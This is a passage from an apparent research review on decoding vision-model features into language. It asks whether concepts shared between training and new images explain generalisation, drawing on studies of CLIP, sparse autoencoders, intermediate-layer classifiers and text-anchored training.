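The main tests used the model Qwen3-VL-4B and photographs with labelled objects. For each kind of question, DaP and an ordinary trained probe had 16 sample pictures for each of four "seen" concepts. A trained probe can't name any others, but DaP can, because J connects the features to the model's entire vocabulary. The unseen concepts comprised 27 colours, 10 materials, 17 shapes, 21 activities and 1,313 object names. All results are percentages:

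| Test | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, correct: trained probe | 55.0 | 63.6 | 51.9 | 80.3 | 86.8 |
| Seen, correct: DaP | 72.5 | 78.9 | 65.5 | 84.9 | 78.7 |
| Seen, correct: full model | 90.0 | 89.5 | 74.2 | 90.2 | 82.3 |
| Unseen, correct: DaP | 51.2 | 65.8 | 53.9 | 42.3 | 24.3 |
| Unseen, correct: full model | 72.1 | 77.4 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 28.5 |
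| Seen, steered: trained probe | 26.0 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| Seen, steered: DaP | 83.5 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 43.8 |
| Unseen, steered: DaP | 25.2 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 35.1 | 20.7 |

The "steered" rows show how often the model gave the target answer to a differently worded question after the change. The gap between decoding and use is especially clear for object names. The trained probe was better than DaP at recognising the object, but moving the features along the probe's direction changed the model's answer to the target less than 10% of the time, and this rate fell to 5.0% with 256 pictures per concept. The probe's direction can therefore be used to identify the object's name, but it has little influence on the model's answer.

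DaP's directions were also more selective. The researchers adjusted the steering strength so that each method reached its target in 40% of cases, then checked what else had changed. When they steered yes-or-no answers about attributes, DaP also changed the object's name in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the trained probe.

The linear approximation still misses much of what the model does. When DaP chose freely from its shortlist, its first answer matched the model's in only 28–38% of cases, depending on the test, and the model's answer was among DaP's top five in 52–65%. For some attributes, such as "laughing" and "black haired", the model was right more than 93% of the time, while neither DaP nor the trained probe exceeded 67%. These attributes describe a small part of a person, and averaging the image vectors over the whole person may have diluted the information. The model may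 therefore use a concept that a linear method fails to find.

Other errors came from the words themselves. When asked to name orange-coloured objects that were not oranges, DaP answered "orange" 20% of the time, compared with 4% for the full model. For the question "What state is this in?", its shortlist included California, Texas and Florida. Both errors could distort a word count, but only the second is obvious from the words alone.

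DaP studies models that already include a language model, so its results concern what that language model uses to answer questions. If a translator like TExplain's were attached to an ordinary classifier, which has no language model, the same derivatives would show which change in the features makes the translator's decoder write "water", but the decoder plays no part in the classification.

A researcher could take this direction as d and calculate d · u with the classifier's own weights. In the two-feature example, a translator that detects water correctly would give the direction (1, 1) and a result of 0, which is right for a classifier that doesn't use water. But a translator that infers water from ducks would give the duck's direction, (1, −1), and a result of 2, so the classifier would seem to use water when it uses only the duck. To rule this out, the researcher would need to compare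 d with how the features actually change between images of the same duck on grass and on water.

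## Whether shared concepts explain success on unseen images

When the same words are common in the text decoded from both training and held-out images, the concepts they name may explain why a model succeeds on new images. Suppose a classifier has learned that ducks have flat bills and webbed feet. A new photograph shows an unfamiliar duck with a similar bill and feet, so its features resemble those of the training ducks and the classifier gives the right answer. If "bill" and "feet" are frequent in both sets of decoded text, a researcher could conclude that the model succeeded because of these shared concepts.

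If nothing in the features carried over from training images to new ones, no classifier could do better than chance on new images. The shared-concept explanation also requires that the decoded words name the features that carry over and that the classifier uses those features, which is doubtful.

### What the explanation predicts

If the explanation is right, more overlap between the two sets of decoded text should go with higher accuracy on held-out pictures. A researcher could check this at several levels:

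- Models whose decoded text overlaps more should be more accurate on the same held-out pictures.
- For a single model, classes with more overlap should have higher accuracy.
- Within a class, the model should more often be right about pictures whose decoded words were common in training.

When models are compared on the same pictures, the image-only baseline is the same for all of them, so it can't explain differences in their accuracy. The type of training could explain them, because encoders that learned from captions or class labels have features that are easier to put into words and may also be more robust for other reasons. A fair comparison would use models with the same architecture and type of training. It would also need quite a few of them, since a correlation across ten models has to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

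The baseline matters more when comparing classes. If new pictures of goldfish look like the training pictures and new pictures of wardrobes don't, goldfish will probably have higher overlap and higher accuracy, whatever the model encodes. Ordinary captions would overlap more for goldfish too. To support the explanation, overlap in the decoded text must therefore predict accuracy even among classes whose captions overlap equally.

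For single pictures, the comparison can become circular. When a picture's features resemble those of ducks in the training images, the classifier tends to answer "duck" and the translator tends to write "duck", so the overlap doesn't explain the classifier's answer. Leaving class names and their synonyms out of the count would help, but the translator may also add "pond" and "swimming" for every picture with duck-like features.

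No published study appears to have tested any of these predictions with decoded text. Taghanaki and colleagues compared word clouds for training and test pictures and measured accuracy, but didn't relate the word clouds to accuracy. The closest evidence comes from studies that measure shared concepts without using words.

### Evidence from neurons

Earlier work found that pictures from a different distribution activate different neurons. *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (2021) therefore proposes training a network so that original and altered versions of the training pictures activate more of the same neurons, in the hope that new pictures will too. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) reports that a measure of how fully the training data covers the neurons' activity correlates positively with generalisation across several architectures and datasets.

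*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested the networks on microscope images and on pictures of rangoli, a South Asian art form of geometric and floral patterns. ImageNet has no class for either. Pictures of each kind activated the networks much less consistently than pictures of a familiar class did, and the networks' predictions were scattered over many unrelated labels. This result is expected if coherent features depend on concepts learned in training. But the networks had no correct label to give, so the experiment can't show whether sharing concepts leads to accuracy.

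These results support the idea that something a network learns in training carries over to unseen images. They don't show that what carries over corresponds to a word, since a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

### From photographs to drawings

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained their own CLIP models to control which styles of picture each model saw. Most of the pictures they used to vary the style came from DomainNet, which has 345 kinds of object as photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles.

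They set aside 15 of the 345 classes, including lions, bananas and saxophones, and tested each model on pictures of these in one style. The model had to choose among all 345 class names. Every model had seen photographs of the 15 classes, but the training sets differed in what else they contained. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in per cent:

| Training pictures | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
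|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs, and the other 330 classes in the test style | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| All of the above | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| All of the above, and the 15 classes in the test style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

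Training on other styles helped a lot with clipart and sketches, even when the model had never seen the test style, but made no difference for paintings. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures also improved with more styles but remained less accurate than CLIP.

Surprisingly, training on images of 330 classes in the test style did not help the models recognize the other 15 in that style. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned the shortcut of assigning every sketch to one of those 330 classes. To test this, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of things that weren't among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on sketches of the 15 classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%.

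This is a problem for the simple version of the explanation. A model that has seen sketches in training should encode "sketch" for both training and test pictures, so the word would count as a shared concept. But here it probably caused errors, because the model had linked it to the wrong classes.

#### Shared features and shared circuits

To measure sharing, Kempf and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the models' final image vectors. For each of the 15 classes, they found the most important SAE features in each style and calculated what percentage of them two styles had in common. They used models trained with a larger base set, CC12M, because the SAEs found poor features in the others. The table combines the increase in sharing with the increase in accuracy for models with the same base set, both in percentage points relative to the model trained almost only on photographs:

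| Added training pictures | Test style | Shared features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four other styles | Clipart | +7.1 | +6.5 |
| The four other styles | Sketches | +4.1 | +2.9 |
| The four other styles, and 330 classes in the test style | Clipart | +6.9 | +9.1 |
| The four other styles, and 330 classes in the test style | Sketches | +3.4 | +3.4 |

Sharing and accuracy increased together in all four cases, as the explanation predicts. But for both clipart and sketches, the more accurate of the two models shared slightly fewer features, though this may be due to chance. Kempf and colleagues report this measure only for clipart and sketches, where accuracy improved most. Paintings would have been a useful check, because the explanation predicts no increase in sharing where accuracy doesn't improve.

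Shared features in CLIP's final image vectors may also be partly a consequence of accurate classification rather than its cause. If CLIP correctly classifies both a photograph and a sketch of a lion, both image vectors must be closer to the text vector for "lion" than to that for any other class, so they will tend to have features in common.

The quickdraw results suggest that sharing in the final vector isn't enough. With all the styles in training, a model classified 50.7% of doodles correctly for classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% for the 15 classes it hadn't. Its vectors for doodles were clearly separate from those for other styles. Kempf and colleagues thought captions such as "a doodle of a lion" might have caused this separation, so they trained a model on captions that never mentioned the style. The vectors for doodles then aligned better with the rest, but accuracy on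 the 15 classes was only 0.7%. An aligned vector can still be in the wrong place, for instance if the model puts a doodle of a lion among the photographs of tigers.

For each class and style, they then found the neurons in this second model that contributed most to the prediction, and the earlier neurons that most influenced those. Together, these neurons form a network called a circuit. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, circuits for doodles scored 0.218 when compared with those for other styles, while circuits for the other styles scored 0.268. Doodles also shared fewer important neurons with the other styles and had less similar features in the middle layers.

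Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires enough sharing of intermediate features and circuits. The evidence is suggestive, but it rests on one style on which generalisation failed badly, and the gap of 0.05 doesn't show how much sharing is enough. They also didn't test whether directly increasing the sharing of circuits would raise accuracy.

The same decoded word can come from different processing. The second model recognised nearly half the doodles in familiar classes, partly through separate circuits. Text decoded from its final vectors might well include the word "dog" for both doodles and photographs of dogs. The model's failure on new classes of doodle suggests that it had learned much of each style separately, so the shared word could wrongly suggest a general concept of dogs that the model could apply in any style.

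### Sparse-autoencoder features on new versions of ImageNet

If the concepts found in training pictures explain success on new ones, a classifier that works only from those concepts should do well on new pictures too. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, did an experiment that bears on this. They trained SAEs on the features that three encoders computed for ImageNet's training pictures. They then trained a linear classifier on the SAE features and another on the original features, and tested both on four shifted datasets: new photographs (V2), sketches, hard natural photographs (A) and artistic renditions (R). Each cell gives the accuracy with the original features, then with SAE features, in per cent:

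| Encoder | ImageNet validation | V2 | Sketches | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 → 83.8 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 → 81.9 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 → 78.3 | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The paper presents this as better generalisation, but accuracy on the shifted datasets rose in only five of twelve cases. The largest change was an 8.8-point drop for DINOv2 on artistic renditions, although the same SAE features worked slightly better than the originals on ordinary photographs. DINOv2's original features evidently contained information useful for art that the SAE, trained on ImageNet, did not preserve in a usable form. The features the SAE extracted from the training pictures therefore accounted for only part of DINOv2's success on new ones.

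DINOv2 and CLIP were trained on far more than ImageNet, so the SAEs were not trained on the same images from which these encoders learned their concepts. The ResNet was trained only on ImageNet, which makes it the better test, and its SAE features did worse on every dataset. The SAEs may simply have been poor at capturing what the encoders had learned. Olson and colleagues also didn't test the explanation directly, because they didn't measure whether a class activates the same SAE features in photographs and in art.

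### Features from earlier layers

Most decoding methods read the penultimate layer, but this layer may not be where the most general features are. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, froze trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to the features of each layer. In one version of the experiment, they fitted these classifiers only to the original training pictures and used some shifted pictures to choose the best layer. Accuracy in the worst group improved greatly:

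| Dataset | Penultimate layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (several spurious correlations) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The gains were much smaller for changes of style. They were about two percentage points on silhouettes and on pictures whose shape and texture conflict, 0.9 points on ImageNet-A and 0.3 points on ImageNet-R. So the choice of layer seems to matter most when the training pictures contain a spurious correlation.

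On Waterbirds, the earlier layer had a clear advantage only when classifiers were fitted to the biased training pictures. Worst-group accuracy was then 86.7% for the layer before the penultimate one and 79.4% for the penultimate layer. With classifiers fitted to validation pictures, where the background is unrelated to the bird, the accuracies were 94.0% and 93.9%. Both layers therefore contained the information needed to recognise the birds, but a classifier trained on biased pictures was more likely to use that information when fitted to the earlier layer.

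Uselis and Oh suggest that the penultimate layer is too specialised to the training pictures, perhaps because it has memorised the rare ones. To test this, they measured how far new pictures are from training pictures of the same group, such as blond men in CelebA:

sensitivity = |1 − D(training, test) / D(training, training)|

Here D is the average squared distance between the features of two pictures. If D is 1.0 between training pictures and 1.5 between test and training pictures, the sensitivity is 0.5. If the test pictures are no further from the training pictures than the training pictures are from each other, the sensitivity is zero. For rare groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, the sensitivity was considerably higher in the penultimate layer than in earlier ones.

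A researcher who decodes only the penultimate layer could therefore miss shared concepts. New pictures of waterbirds on land might produce different words from the training pictures at that layer but similar words at an earlier one. The researcher would conclude that the network had never learned a concept common to both sets, when later layers had only obscured it. The penultimate layer is still the right one for explaining the classifier's answers, because the classifier's final step uses that layer's features.

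DeViL can decode several layers, but the overlap between training and new pictures is hard to compare across layers. Text from early layers is vaguer, and vague words like "yellow" and "square" will be common in the text for almost any two sets of pictures. A possible solution, suggested by Uselis and Oh's formula, is to split the training pictures in half, measure the overlap between the halves at each layer, and compare it with the overlap between training and new pictures at the same layer.

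This problem may be less serious for vision transformers, such as the one that TExplain decodes. When Uselis and Oh fitted classifiers to many shifted images, using earlier layers improved the accuracy of ResNets by 1.6 to 16.8 points on four datasets. For transformers, it changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +1.3 points on three datasets.

The later layers have advantages for other purposes. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) studied how well each layer can be used to detect pictures outside the known classes. For most encoders, the final layer was the best single layer, although combining it with selected earlier ones often worked better still. The two findings are compatible, because a layer that reacts strongly to unfamiliar pictures is useful for detecting them but less useful for classifying them.

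### Separating content from style

Some researchers use language to make a model rely on what different styles have in common. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, began with a small count of words in captions describing how styles differ. For each class, they subtracted CLIP's average vector for photographs from its average vector for pictures in another style, such as sketches or sculptures, and used ConZIC to turn the difference into a caption. Across all classes, the most common words named the style, such as "sketch" and "sculpture", or the background, such as "white".

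They then tried to stop concept bottleneck models, which classify pictures by their scores for named concepts, from relying on concepts whose scores change with style. Suppose a photograph of an apple scores 0.8 for "red" and 0.7 for "round", while a sketch of one scores 0.1 and 0.7. With a weight of 1 on each concept, the total for "apple" falls from 1.5 for the photograph to 0.8 for the sketch. With a weight of 0 on "red" and 2 on "round", the total is 1.4 for both.

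To push the weights in this direction, Zeng and colleagues add a penalty during training:

penalty = average of |W · a|

*W* contains the weights that connect concepts to classes, and *a* estimates how much each concept score changes with the style. The method calculates *a* entirely from text, so it needs no pictures in the new style. It compares each concept with the difference between CLIP's vectors for phrases such as "a sketch of an apple" and "a photo of an apple", then averages the results over all classes and 200 styles suggested by a language model.

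The penalty raised accuracy on new styles by about three points on average and left accuracy on photographs almost unchanged. For one type of classifier, accuracy on sculptures of animals rose from 74.6% to 80.0%. This fits the view that some errors come from relying on concepts that don't carry over to new styles. However, when Zeng and colleagues used only styles unrelated to the test pictures, they still got about 40–60% of the improvement on each of four datasets. They think this is because the descriptions of different styles overlap. The penalty may also help more generally, by making the classifier depend less on any concept that varies.

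Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the shared-concept explanation. They asked a language model to list only concepts that don't depend on style, and trained classifiers on those alone. If shared concepts were enough for success, this should have helped consistently, but it worked well only in some cases, such as when the training pictures were photographs or sketches from PACS, a dataset of seven classes in four styles. The results also depended heavily on how they worded the request. They suggest that the same concept can look very different from one style to another, as a deer's antlers do in a photograph and in a cartoon. The same word may therefore refer to different features in different styles. The experiment is weak evidence against the explanation, since the language model may have chosen the concepts badly.

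Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, used text to train the image encoder itself. They gave each class a fixed target, or anchor, which is CLIP's text vector for a phrase like "a photo of a house". They then trained the encoder to minimise

L = L_sem + 0.1 L_align + L_comp

L_sem is small when each picture is closer to its own class's anchor than to other classes' anchors, and L_align is small when the average direction of a class matches its anchor. L_comp is the negative length of the class's average vector, so it is lower when pictures of a class have similar features. For example, the average of two vectors of length 1 has length 1 if they point the same way and 0.71 if they are at right angles.

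Lyou and colleagues trained on all but one style and tested on the remaining one. As a control, they replaced the text vectors with random vectors, which have no connection to the meaning of the class. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

| Method | PACS (7 classes) | OfficeHome (65 classes) | DomainNet (345 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method in their comparison | 89.4% | 74.4% | 48.0% |
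| Random anchors | 95.5% | 76.6% | 36.4% |
| Text anchors | 96.9% | 79.0% | 58.3% |

On PACS, the meaning of the text contributed only 1.4 points. Most of the gain over earlier methods must have come from other parts of the training, such as the fixed targets and the pressure to represent pictures of the same class similarly. On DomainNet, the text mattered far more, perhaps because it places similar classes near each other. When only the background changed, text anchors reached 95.7% accuracy on the NICO++ dataset, compared with 82.6% for the best earlier method. Lyou and colleagues caution that leakage may affect such benchmarks, since pretrained encoders may have been trained on similar pictures.

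These results support the general idea that features common to several styles improve accuracy on a new one. They also show how uninformative decoded text could become for such a model. If the training worked perfectly, every picture of a house would have the same features, and a translator would produce the same sentences for all of them. The text for training and new pictures would then overlap perfectly whenever the model was right. The sentences might mention a roof and a garden because captions of houses often do. Both words would look like shared concepts that explain the model's success, although the features would only indicate that the picture showed a house.

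### The same words with different accuracy

Even when the decoded words are right about the features, the same words can accompany very different accuracy. Suppose that two classifiers trained on Waterbirds both encode the bird and the background, so that "bird", "water" and "tree" are common in their decoded text for training and new pictures alike. One classifier decides entirely by the background. The other decides by the bird and is right 90% of the time, whatever the background:

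| Classifier | New pictures with the usual 95% match | New pictures with a 50% match |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the background | 95% | 50% |
| Relies on the bird | 90% | 90% |

The overlap in words is the same for both classifiers, so it can't explain why their accuracy differs. On pictures with the usual match, "water" explains the success of the classifier that relies on the background, but not the other's. A researcher who saw only the words would have to give both the same explanation.

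In the Waterbirds experiment by Uselis and Oh, two classifiers used the same frozen features from the penultimate layer, so a translator would produce identical text for both, even though their worst-group accuracies differed by 14.5 points.

### Success without a shared word

A model can also succeed through a shared concept that never appears in the text. Ravens and crows are both large black birds, but in flight a raven's tail is wedge-shaped and a crow's is fan-shaped. Suppose one classifier has learned this difference and tells the two apart in 90% of new pictures, while another has not and does no better than chance. People usually write captions like "a black bird flying over a field", so a translator trained on captions may produce "black", "bird" and "flying" for both classifiers and both species, with no word about the tail. The word counts would then show the same overlap in every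 case.

Here the idea behind the explanation would be correct, but the words for the shared concept would be missing. The first classifier succeeds because it learned a concept in training that also applies to the new pictures. Without those words, a researcher might wrongly conclude that it succeeded for some other reason, or credit "black" and "bird", which don't help to separate the species.

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) shows that image features can hold information that carries over to a different set of pictures, even when the model can't put that information into words. The paper tested models on simple geometric tasks, such as judging whether two circles touch or overlap. The models often failed, but a linear classifier trained on their frozen image features reached 99% accuracy on the two-circle task. When trained only on circles that were close together, the classifier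 also reached 100% on circles that were far apart, although training on distant circles and testing on close ones worked less well. In a task that involved counting the points where two lines cross, the information was still present after the features passed through the model's translator.

Masking parts of the pictures could reveal a concept that almost never appears in the decoded text, whereas decoding more pictures would not. If covering the tail reduced accuracy much more than covering an equally large part of the wing, in both the training and the new pictures, the classifier would be relying on the tail in both, whether or not the text mentioned it.
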